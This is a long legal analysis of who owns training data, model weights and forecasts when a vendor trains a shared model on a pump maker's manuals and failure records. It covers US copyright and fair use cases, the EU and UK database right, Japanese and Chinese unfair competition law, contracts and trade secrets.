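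In a related case, Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google after its chatbot, now called Gemini, summarised one of the publisher's articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether training a chatbot reproduces the articles, whether the mining exception covers it, and who is responsible when an answer repeats an article. An adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the judges, whose ruling will bind the German courts in GEMA's case but not the English courts.

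Even if other courts follow the Munich judges, the pump maker still has to show that the model memorised something that copyright protects. The repeated safety warnings that a model is most likely to memorise may be too standard for copyright to protect. A page about an unusual seal is more clearly the pump maker's own work, but it may have appeared only once in the training data, which makes memorisation less likely.

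An output filter would also be a weaker defence in Munich than in London, because the memorised text stays in the weights, which would still be a copy under the Munich court's reasoning.

### Fair use when the result competes with the source

American cases have mostly been about whether developers may copy works to train a model. Developers usually claim fair use as a defence, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is "transformative"; the nature of the work; how much the defendant took; and the effect on the market for the work. The pump maker gave the vendor its manuals willingly, so the vendor would need this defence only if it trained on them beyond what the contract allowed.

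The first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training sided with the copyright owner, Thomson Reuters. The case was about headnotes, the short summaries of a judgment's points of law in the company's legal research service, Westlaw. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million public judgments. Ross closed the service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

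In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained that Ross hired LegalEase Solutions, which worked with a subcontractor, Morae Global, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo asked a legal question and gave four to six passages from judgments, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote used for the question, so Ross's model also learned from the matches that Westlaw's editors had made.

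An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. The trial judge compared each one with the memo and the judgment, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. On appeal, Ross did not dispute the copying or its responsibility for what the contractors did. A vendor that pays another firm to turn a client's manuals into training questions could likewise be responsible for that firm's copying.

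On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes in detail how the court dealt with each fair use factor.

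Ross's best argument was that its users never saw a headnote. The court answered that Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross had used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross compared itself to Google Books, which scanned whole libraries to make them searchable, but Google Books did not replace the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross also cited cases that let software developers copy code when they had to, for example to make programs work together. But Ross could have written its questions from the public judgments, and the court replied that "ease is not a justification for copying".

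The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross, because they were published and largely factual. Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, ten times the number the court ruled on, so the figure probably includes headnotes that were still in dispute. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them. The fourth factor, market effect, weighed against Ross because it had built a substitute for Westlaw.

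The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had a different view of how much Ross took. The law firm FKKS reports that he counted this factor in Ross's favour because no headnotes appeared in the answers. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025), he changed his mind on the case as a whole after leaving parts of it to a jury in 2023. So the result was not obvious, even on facts that favoured the copyright owner.

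The appeals court did not decide whether a headnote that repeats a court's words exactly would qualify for copyright, because none of the 2,243 did. It also did not rule on Westlaw's topic index, the Key Number System, because Ross had not challenged the index's originality in its briefs. Ross's system could only return existing text, which limits what the case can settle about models that write their own.

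Critics object to both halves of the ruling. The non-profit Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court "gets merger wrong". Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, since protecting the sentence would mean protecting the idea. The doctrine may apply to a one-sentence statement of a legal rule. The objection matters for the pump maker because there are also few ways to word an instruction like "check the bearing before replacing the seal".

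*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) criticised the trial court for barely explaining why Ross's copying differed from copying that courts had allowed in earlier cases, such as those over Google Books and a plagiarism checker that stored students' essays. The appeals court explained this more fully. Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December and that Ross plans to go to the Supreme Court.

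The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reads the decision much more broadly. The group filed a brief for Thomson Reuters in 2025. After the ruling, the group's Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning also threatens developers of generative models. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court was careful to say this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

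Two California judges had already ruled on generative models in June 2025, and the Third Circuit's decision does not bind them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books, including printed books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, was highly transformative and a fair use. The authors complained that the model would produce competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that schools teach children to write. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup did not accept that as fair use. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

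Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the 13 authors had offered no good evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought a flood of AI-written books could cause such harm, and that training without permission would be illegal in many cases.

| Case | What the developer copied | What it built | Was the training fair use? |
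|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026, on appeal) | 2,243 headnotes | A rival legal search engine | No |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Books, some bought and many pirated | A general-purpose model | Yes, but the pirated library was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Pirated books | A general-purpose model | Yes, for lack of evidence of market harm |

*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) points to several differences between Ross's case and those against the large developers, such as how directly Ross competed with Westlaw and how little creativity went into the headnotes. The judges also disagree about which losses count as market harm. Bibas included harm to a potential market for legal data to train AI. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licences, partly because an owner loses a fee only if the law already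 requires the developer to pay one, which makes the argument circular.

The pump maker's vendor falls somewhere between Ross and Anthropic. Its shared model serves the pump maker's rivals, but it competes with the manuals only if customers would otherwise have used them. If the pump maker sells a troubleshooting service based on its guides, and the vendor trains the shared model on those guides to answer the same questions for other manufacturers' engineers, the case looks a lot like Ross, even if no answer contains a sentence from the guides. If the shared model only forecasts failures, it is hard to see how it harms the market for the manuals.

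The vendor's position is worse than Anthropic's in one respect, because Anthropic owned the printed books it scanned, while the vendor has the manuals only for the purposes in its contract. If the vendor keeps them after the contract ends in case they are useful for later training, a court might treat the stored copy as a separate use, as Judge Alsup did with Anthropic's pirated library.

Fair use is a defence only to copyright claims, so a vendor that broke a promise not to train would normally still be in breach of contract. American courts sometimes throw out contract claims that just repeat a copyright claim, as happened to a lyrics website in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). A promise to keep the manuals confidential goes beyond what copyright covers, so a claim for breaking it would probably survive.

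### Whether the vendor has copyright in the weights

Developers often act as if they own copyright in their weights. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a tool for downloading them. No court seems to have decided whether weights qualify for copyright, and the case that they do is weak under American law.

The main obstacle to copyright in the weights is that a work needs a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright in a picture that Stephen Thaler said his machine had made on its own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). In the model with one weight, the vendor chose the form of the rule, the starting value of 2 and the step size, but the 4.9 came from the two records and the arithmetic.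 Another vendor with the same rule and records would get about the same number, so the weight looks more like a measurement than a piece of writing.

A vendor claiming copyright in a model's weights could rely on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde. Although a camera had made the image, the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. The developer of a large model likewise chooses the data, the network design and when to stop training, and different choices give different weights. The vendor's argument is weaker, though, because Sarony could picture the portrait in advance, while no developer can predict the value of a given weight. Developers do plan how the model will behave, but American copyright does not protect a system or method of operation. The cost of training does not help the vendor either, because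 American copyright rewards originality rather than effort.

The vendor might instead call the weights a compilation, which copyright can protect if someone has selected or arranged the contents in an original way. If the vendor's engineers loaded everything that 40 clients sent, they selected nothing. If they picked the most informative failures out of each client's logs, the vendor may own a copyright in the resulting dataset, though not in the facts it contains, but nobody could recognise that selection in the weights.

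The pump maker might also claim rights over the shared model by arguing that the weights are a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an older one, like a translation or a film of a novel. In 2023, at an earlier stage of the Meta case, Chhabria rejected such a claim as "nonsensical" because a language model is not an adaptation of anyone's book. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another California judge let artists pursue the theory that an image model contains compressed copies of their work. The US Copyright Office took a middle position in May 2025, saying that the answer depends on whether the model has memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. This is close to the Munich court's approach.

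Even if the pump maker won this argument, it would not own the shared model. Under American law, the maker of an authorised derivative work owns only what it added, and copyright does not extend to any part that uses the older work unlawfully. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), the writer of an unauthorised outline for a fourth *Rocky* film could not claim copyright in it. If a court found that the weights adapt the manuals without permission, the vendor would have infringed the pump maker's copyright and would lose any copyright of its own in the parts affected.

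The base model's developer might use the same theory to claim the adapter as an adaptation of W₀. The developer can't do so if W₀ has no copyright. If W₀ does have copyright, the claim is stronger for a merged model (W₀ + BA) than for the adapter file alone, which contains the numbers in B and A but none from W₀.

UK law is better for the vendor because it gives copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating it, which would probably be the firm that set up the training. The work would still have to be original, and it is uncertain whether a work without a human author can be. In December 2024 the government proposed abolishing the rule on computer-generated works.

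If there is no copyright in weights, many contract clauses that assign ownership of a model have less effect than they appear to. Google's older terms gave Google the intellectual property in clients' tuned models, and Japan's model contracts let the parties choose who gets copyright in a trained model. Such a clause may still determine whether each party can use the weights, but the owner it names might have no claim except under trade secret law against a stranger who has copied them.

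### What copyright gives the pump maker and the vendor

When the contract ends, copyright is most useful to the pump maker for controlling copies of its manuals. The vendor's permission to copy them has normally ended too, so the pump maker can demand that the vendor stop copying them into new training sets or the retrieval index. Training the shared model on them without permission would also infringe copyright, unless the vendor has a defence. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence infringes copyright only if the breach involves an act the copyright owner controls, such as copying. Training makes copies, but running the finished model does not unless the model has memorised a passage.

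That distinction affects the earlier dispute about whether running a model still counts as using the data. A contract can define "use" broadly enough to include forecasts, but copyright can't stop a forecast that contains nothing from the manual. The pump maker could still ask a court to order the vendor to destroy the shared model. American law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, which might cover a model that reproduces the manual. As with a breach of contract, a judge would probably hesitate to order this if the vendor could remove the passage some other way.

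A copyright claim might also bring in more money than a contract claim. In the United States, an owner that registered its work before the infringement began can ask for statutory damages instead of proving its loss. These run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With 30 separately published and registered manuals, the pump maker could claim between $22,500 and $900,000, or up to $4.5 million for wilful infringement, compared with the $100,000 a year it paid the vendor. Few manufacturers register their manuals, though, and without registration the pump maker would have to prove how much the copying cost it or earned the vendor. In either case, the pump maker would have to check whether the contract's liability cap covers copyright claims.

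The vendor has copyright in the software its staff wrote, including the programs that train and run the model. It probably has no copyright in the adapter or the shared model in the United States, but it may have some in the UK. This hardly matters while the weights stay on the vendor's servers. But if the vendor gave the pump maker a copy of the adapter, it would need a contract to stop the pump maker from passing the copy on, and the contract would not bind anyone the pump maker gave it to.

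Copyright probably doesn't protect the forecasts either, since no person writes them. The vendor can assign any rights it has in them to the pump maker, as OpenAI does with its outputs, but it may have none.

Neither side gets much from copyright in the twenty years of readings, although the readings are probably where the shared model learned most of what the pump maker's competitors would pay for. The pump maker might have a better claim to the collection as a whole, depending on which country's law applies.

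## Facts, databases and countries without a database right

Under American law, the pump maker does not own the failure records just because it spent twenty years collecting them, though it may assume it does. The leading case, Feist v. Rural (1991), concerned a telephone directory.

In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled for a directory publisher that had copied another company's telephone listings. Rural published a free directory of its subscribers in north-west Kansas. Feist wanted to include them in a directory covering a much larger area, and when Rural refused to sell a licence, Feist used the listings anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to catch copiers. Justice O'Connor explained that a person who finds a fact does not create it,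 so facts have no author. The Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had treated copyright as a reward for hard work.

A compiler can have copyright in an original selection or arrangement of facts, but O'Connor called this protection "thin", because others may take the same facts and arrange them differently. Rural had listed every subscriber in alphabetical order, which was too obvious to count as original. The pump maker's log probably isn't original either, because it lists every failure in date order, as engineers need a complete log. Even if its arrangement were protected, a vendor that trains a model on the readings doesn't keep that arrangement.

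Clients that plant false records in their data may be able to prove copying, but that proof may not be enough to win. Rural's invented listings proved that Feist had copied, and Rural still lost. A pump maker that caught its vendor this way would also need a contract or a law that forbids the training.

### The European database right

In 1996 the EU introduced a right that does reward investment. Sganga (2023), in *Sui generis protection of non-creative databases*, calls it "a worldwide novelty". The recitals in EUmonitor's *Directive 1996/9* show that legislators worried Europe was investing too little in databases compared with the countries that produced most of them. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (1996) kept copyright for databases with an original selection or arrangement and added a separate right for databases that took a substantial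 investment to make, whether or not copyright protects them or their contents. The UK kept its own version of the right after leaving the EU.

To claim the right, the pump maker must show that it has a database, which the directive defines as a collection of independent items arranged systematically and accessible individually. A log in which an engineer can look up any failure easily fits that definition. The pump maker must also be the database's "maker", the party that took the initiative and the financial risk. Subcontractors don't count, so a vendor that only cleans the records for a fee probably gains no right in them. The maker normally has to be based in the EU, so an American pump maker would have no EU database right even if its vendor trained the model in Germany.

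Substantial investment is the hardest condition to meet, because the EU's Court of Justice counts only some kinds of spending. The British Horseracing Board kept a database of horses and races that cost about £4 million a year to assemble, according to the case summary *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*. The bookmaker William Hill put some of the race details on its betting site, and the Board sued. The court's press release, *Neither the obtaining, verification nor presentation of the contents* (2004), explains that money spent on finding, checking or presenting existing material counts, but money spent on creating the material does not. The Board decided when each race would take place and which horses would run, so the details William Hill used were data the Board had created. On the same day, the court refused the database right altogether to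 football leagues that wanted to protect their fixture lists.

When the horseracing case returned to England, the Court of Appeal applied this distinction in *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd* (2005). The Board argued that it gathered and checked information like any other database maker. Lord Justice Jacob answered that only the Board could produce the official list, so the list did not consist of existing material (quoted by the legal news service Out-Law).

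The pump maker's position is better than the Board's. A bearing fails whether or not anyone records it, so a failure record describes something that already exists. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2013), the English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly that analysts who recorded goals as they watched matches were collecting data rather than creating it. The pump maker's part numbers and maintenance schedules are more like football fixtures, because the company created them.

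The right lasts for fifteen years from the January after the maker completes the database. If the pump maker completed its log in 2026, the right would last until the start of 2042. A separate log for a product line that it discontinued in 2008 would have been free to use since the start of 2024. But a substantial new investment starts a new term, so a log that the pump maker keeps adding to and checking could stay protected for much longer.

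### Whether training is extraction

The maker of a protected database can stop others from extracting a substantial part of its contents or making a substantial part available to the public. Extracting means transferring the contents to another medium "by any means or in any form". Courts decide whether a part is substantial by comparing it with the database it came from. The vendor took all of the pump maker's records, so it does not matter that they make up only 2.5 per cent of the records it holds for all 40 clients.

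Copying the records into a training set is extraction. The contract permits this during the term, but the vendor needs another justification to make a new training set after the contract ends. The EU's text and data mining exception covers database rights as well as copyright, and the pump maker can exclude it in the same way, with a clause that bans training.

It is much less clear that the finished model contains anything the vendor extracted. In the model with one weight, two pumps' vibration readings and failure dates produced the number 4.9, and nobody can recover either record from it. The Court of Justice has interpreted extraction broadly. In *Directmedia* (2008), a publisher used a university's list of important poems as a guide for an anthology. The publisher judged each poem itself and took the texts from elsewhere, but the court held that this could still be extraction. Even so,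 a reader could find the list's entries in the anthology, whereas a general pattern in the shared model is not an entry from the pump maker's log.

But if an adapter has memorised enough of the log to reproduce much of it, training has probably moved the contents to another medium, and the Munich court's reasoning about song lyrics would support the pump maker. A few memorised records out of thousands would probably not be a substantial part of the log, unless they had cost the pump maker a lot to collect.

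The pump maker would also have to show harm. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), a search engine had copied job advertisements from several websites to its own server so that people could search them all at once. The Court of Justice of the EU found both extraction and making available to the public, but said that a website could forbid them only if they threatened its chance of recovering its investment. Judges have to weigh that risk against the interest of users and competitors in building new products from the information. Some scholars see this as a departure from earlier cases. Pashaeva's *Sui Generis Database Protection and Data-Sharing Obligations for Smart Balls in Football* (2026) quotes one who calls it a "harm-based" threshold.

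This test could defeat the pump maker's claim even if the vendor had plainly copied the log. The pump maker earns its money from pumps and would have kept the records anyway to honour its warranties and improve its designs. If the vendor sells better forecasts to the pump maker's rivals, the pump maker may lose some pump sales, but a court might not see that as a threat to the investment in the log. The claim would be much stronger if the pump maker sold its own forecasting service and the vendor used the log to offer a cheaper one. The court has said the right should prevent something close to that, a "parasitical competing product".

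### Whether the weights are a database

The vendor probably can't claim a database right of its own in the weights, because the items in a database must be separable without losing their value. In his opinion in the CV-Online case, Advocate General Szpunar summarised the earlier judgments as requiring each item to have "autonomous informative value". A failure record meets this requirement, since an engineer can learn something from it even if every other record is missing. The weights are a large, ordered collection of numbers, and the vendor can look up any one of them, but nobody can learn anything from one weight out of 175 billion on its own.

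The vendor would probably fail the investment condition as well. Training creates the weights, so spending on chips and electricity is more like the cost of deciding which horses will run than the cost of finding existing data. The vendor therefore can't count on the database right, or on copyright, to protect a leaked model.

The vendor has a better claim to the training set. If it collected records from 40 manufacturers, corrected their errors and put them into one format, it may be the maker of a new database, with rights alongside those of each manufacturer. Labels are harder to classify, because someone who decides that a failure was "seal, early stage" may be creating data rather than collecting it. The retrieval index could also be a database, since its passages are independent and the system finds them one at a time. If the pump maker paid for the index and took the risk, it is probably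 the maker. Brown doubts that American or European database rules fit every structure an AI system builds from a company's information, and the index seems to fit them better than the weights do.

### Readings from connected pumps

Many modern pumps have sensors that send their readings to the manufacturer over the internet. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which also helps clients switch cloud providers, takes away most of what the pump maker gained from the 1996 directive for that data. Under Article 43, the database right does not apply to data "obtained from or generated by a connected product or related service" within the Act's scope. Legislators did not want manufacturers to use the database right to withhold data from the people who use their machines.

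Before the Act, courts had not settled whether the database right covers data that machines collect. Pashaeva cites a 2010 German ruling that protected motorway toll data, and considers a football with sensors in it. The ball's speed and spin exist whether or not anyone measures them, so recording them looks more like obtaining data than creating it. The same argument would have worked for vibration in a pump. It no longer works for connected pumps in the EU, but it may still work in the UK, where the Act's exclusion does not apply.

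In the pump maker's twenty years of records, the database right does not cover the readings that connected pumps sent in. It might still cover the inspection notes and failures that engineers wrote down by hand. It is unclear whether the right covers a log that combines the two, especially if some readings date from before the Act.

The exclusion may leave the vendor better off than the pump maker. According to Pashaeva, it doesn't affect derived or inferred data, which takes further investment to produce. If the vendor spent months matching each failure to the readings that came before it, the resulting dataset might be protected even though the raw readings are not. Pashaeva expects courts to decide case by case how much processing is enough. The pump maker should therefore have the contract assign it any database right in the prepared data.

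The Act also limits what the pump maker may do with the readings. A manufacturer may use non-personal data from a connected product only under a contract with the product's user, here the factory that runs the pump. It may pass the data to third parties only to fulfill that contract. A pump maker that wants to let a vendor train a shared model on the readings should first check that its contracts with those factories allow this, because otherwise it may be giving the vendor a permission it doesn't have.

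These rules could change under a wider reform of EU data law. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the reform (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Japan and China

Other countries protect some data without treating it as property. Japan amended its Unfair Competition Prevention Act in 2018 to cover "shared data with limited access". The holder must supply the data to selected recipients as a business, have accumulated a significant amount of it, and control access electronically, for example with passwords. Since July 2019, a holder has been able to sue for an injunction or damages against someone who obtained such data by theft or fraud. It can also sue a recipient that got the data legitimately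 but then breached its duties by using it for improper gain or to harm the holder.

The law suits companies that sell weather or machine data to subscribers. A pump maker that gave its log to one vendor for one project might not count as supplying data to selected recipients as a business. The vendor's pooled records would fit the law better if the vendor sold access to them.

Japan's rules partly answer whether running a trained model still counts as using the data. The economy ministry, METI, which also wrote the model contracts for AI development, published guidelines on the 2018 amendment that treat analysing data to develop AI software as a use of the data. Running or selling the trained model is normally not a use if the model has become something different from the original data. That changes if the product contains data substantially the same as the original, so memorised records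 would again put the vendor in a worse position. Under these guidelines, a vendor that obtained the records by fraud would break the law by training on them, but might not by selling forecasts from the finished model.

China relies more heavily on unfair-competition law. In a 2018 case, Taobao, an online marketplace, sued a company that helped people share paid access to its statistics for shopkeepers. A Hangzhou court held that Taobao had no independent property right in the raw data about shoppers. Taobao did have an interest in the statistics it had computed from that data, and it could protect that interest against a competitor. On that reasoning, the value added by processing data belongs to whoever processed it, which would favour the pump maker's vendor.

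In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court extended this kind of protection to a model. The company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model that turns a user's face into a comic-style drawing. It sued the operator of a rival camera app, B612, for using the model's structure and parameters in a similar effect. The court held that Douyin had invested in the structure and parameters, that they gave it a competitive advantage, and that copying them broke the general ban on unfair competition. Douyin did not have to show that the parameters were a copyright work or a database.

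The ruling protects a model's developer against a competitor that copies the model. It doesn't decide what the developer owes to a client whose records it trained on. If the pump maker left with a copy of the adapter and gave it to a new vendor, the old vendor might rely on the Beijing ruling, and the pump maker would answer that it had supplied the records and paid for the training. The Chinese legislature has since added a rule on data itself to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Since 15 October 2025, businesses have been forbidden to use fraud, coercion, circumvention of technical protections or other improper means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. A vendor that received the records under a contract and then used them too widely does not obviously break this rule.

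| Law | Pump maker's failure records | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Only an original selection or arrangement | Probably no protection |
| EU database right | Protected after substantial investment, except data from connected pumps | Probably no protection |
| UK database right | Protected after substantial investment | Probably no protection |
| Japan, limited-access data | Protected if supplied to selected recipients as a business | Uncertain |
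| China, unfair competition | Protected against improper taking | Protected against a copying competitor in the Douyin case |

Switzerland, like the United States, has no separate database right. A pump maker that works with vendors in several countries could therefore have a right to stop extraction from its database in one country but have to rely on its contract in another.

### What a contract does when nobody owns the data

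A contract between the pump maker and the vendor can forbid almost anything they agree on, but it binds only them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, make this point about AI companies that bar users from training competing models on the companies' outputs. If a user posts the outputs online, a competitor that finds them there has not agreed to the terms. Similarly, if the vendor hired a labelling firm without imposing the same restrictions, and that firm passed the pump readings to one of the pump maker's rivals, the pump maker would have no contract with the rival, though it could still sue the vendor.

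A database right would be enforceable against the rival, as the English High Court's ruling in *77m v Ordnance Survey* (2019) illustrates. 77m built Matrix, a dataset with the coordinates of addresses across Great Britain, and wanted to sell access to it. It used data from HM Land Registry and other public bodies, and some of that data came from Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. 77m believed its licences from those bodies allowed this. Mr Justice Birss held that 77m had gone beyond some of the licences and had infringed Ordnance Survey's database right.

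Taking protected data to make Matrix counted as extraction even though Matrix was a new product with a different purpose from the land registers. 77m's licence from the body that supplied the data was no defence once 77m went beyond its terms, because the right belonged to Ordnance Survey. A vendor that receives the pump maker's records through a dealer or consultant should therefore check who made the original database and what the dealer or consultant has permission to do with it. The comparison with a trained model is limited, because 77m used particular entries to place particular addresses, whereas a model's weights depend slightly on every record.

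The holder of a database sometimes has more freedom to restrict its users by contract when it has no database right. Ryanair's website required visitors to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated copying for commercial purposes. PR Aviation, a Dutch price-comparison site, copied the flight data anyway. The directive gives lawful users of a published database some rights that a contract can't remove, including the right to take insubstantial parts of it. PR Aviation relied on those rights. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that they exist only for databases that the directive protects. If Ryanair's database had no protection under the directive, Ryanair could impose whatever limits national contract law allowed.

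European companies have a reason not to worry too much about losing the database right for sensor data, at least against their vendor. EU Law Analysis (2024), a blog that looked at the Data Act from researchers' point of view, warned that holders of excluded databases can still block access with contracts or technical locks. So the pump maker could ban the vendor from training on its vibration readings with or without a database right, as long as the ban doesn't interfere with the factories' rights under the Data Act.

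American law is less predictable. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and contract claims arise under state law. Judges disagree about whether a claim for breaking a promise not to copy is equivalent to copyright when copyright law would allow the copying.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the most helpful case for the pump maker. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories, and it sold consumers a cheap version under a licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online for less. After *Feist*, ProCD could not rely on copyright in the listings, but a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright, because copyright binds everyone while a contract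 binds only the people who accept it.

Other courts have looked at what the contract forbids. The lyrics website Genius accused Google of showing its transcriptions in search results. To prove it, Genius had alternated straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics so that they spelled "red handed" in Morse code. Genius didn't own the copyright in the songs, so it sued over its terms of service, which banned commercial copying. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the contract claim because it was too similar to a copyright claim. Like Rural's invented listings, the apostrophes proved the copying but gave Genius no right to stop it.

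*X v. Bright Data* (2024) went further. Bright Data collected and sold public posts from the social network X, although X's terms banned this. Users keep the copyright in their posts. Judge Alsup held that X could not use its terms to create its own private copyright system, because that would upset the balance Congress had struck between copyright owners and the public.

The pump maker gave private records to one vendor for an agreed purpose, whereas Genius and X put their material on the open internet and tried to control every visitor with standard terms. As with the manuals, a claim for breaking a promise of confidentiality would probably survive. But a clause that only forbids the vendor to "copy or reproduce" the readings after the contract ends is closer to the promise that failed in the Genius case.

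Vendors also can't be sure that their own restrictions are enforceable. Henderson and Lemley argue that if neither weights nor outputs have copyright, licences that depend on copyright lose much of their force, and some courts may refuse to enforce a contract that tries to replace copyright. They add that bans on competition are probably even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. A departing client that trains its own failure model on the vendor's forecasts would therefore have an argument, in some American courts, that the vendor's ban doesn't bind it. Relying on that argument would be risky in Chicago, where *ProCD* is still the law.

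The parties can reduce this uncertainty by choosing which state's law governs the contract and which courts hear disputes, although they can't contract out of the federal Copyright Act. The pump maker should also require the vendor to put the same restrictions on every labelling firm, cloud provider and buyer of the vendor's business that receives the records. If the pump maker wants to enforce those restrictions itself, the contract should require each of these companies to sign an agreement with the pump maker.

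## Confidentiality and trade secrets

Trade secret law comes closer to protecting what a model learned than copyright or the database right does, because it protects valuable information in any form. The pump maker doesn't have to show that its failure log is original or that the weights contain a copy of it. It may also have a claim against companies it never dealt with, if they knew or should have known that they were benefiting from a misused secret.

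### What counts as a trade secret

To be a trade secret under the U.S. Code (2021), information must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and its owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), similarly requires that the information is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. UK law uses the same definition as the directive.

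The failure log probably qualifies as a trade secret. Each factory knows when its own pumps failed, but the directive also covers information that is secret "as a body", and no factory has twenty years of failure records from all the others.

The pattern that warns of a failure three weeks ahead is less certain to qualify as a trade secret. If maintenance engineers across the industry already know it, it isn't secret. A competitor may also discover it independently, or buy one of the pump maker's pumps and test it, which is lawful in the US and the EU. If the vendor's model was the first to find the pattern, the pump maker may not have known it, and would do better to claim the log as its secret and argue that the vendor got the pattern by using the log.

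The contract affects whether the pump maker took reasonable measures to keep the log secret. If it gave the log to several vendors on terms that let them "improve the services", a court might doubt that it did. Many confidentiality clauses also expire a few years after the contract does, and American courts have sometimes counted an expired clause against the owner. The pump maker should ask for a confidentiality duty that lasts as long as the log remains secret.

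### Use without disclosure

Under the American statute, misappropriation includes the "disclosure or use" of a secret without consent by someone who got it under a duty to limit its use. EU law has the same rule, making it unlawful to use a secret in breach of "a contractual or any other duty" to limit its use (Nachtrab, 2019, *The Trade Secrets Directive*). So if the pump maker handed over its log only to get an adapter, the vendor breaks the law when it trains the shared model on the log, even if nobody outside the company sees the records.

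English judges had reached a similar result long before the directive. In *Seager v Copydex* (1967), an inventor mentioned his idea for a carpet grip to a company during talks about another product. The talks failed, and the company later developed a similar grip, honestly believing the idea was its own. The Court of Appeal held that the company had still misused information he gave it in confidence.

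This rule addresses much of Brown's worry about the "knowledge leak". Brown notes that many contractual safeguards control who may possess, disclose or keep information, and were not written to control what a system may learn from it. Suppose one of the pump maker's rivals gets a warning from the shared model three weeks before a seal fails. The rival has never seen the log, and the vendor has disclosed nothing to it that looks like a record. But American lawyers often define "use" by drawing on the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Its examples include relying on a secret "to assist or accelerate research or development", which seems to cover training a better model.

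The rivals themselves are probably not liable. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court considered whether Intel had misappropriated trade secrets by running software that another company had allegedly built with them. The court reasoned that running the software did not use the secrets, just as eating a pie does not use the recipe. A rival that buys forecasts is in much the same position as Intel, while the vendor is more like the company that built the software.

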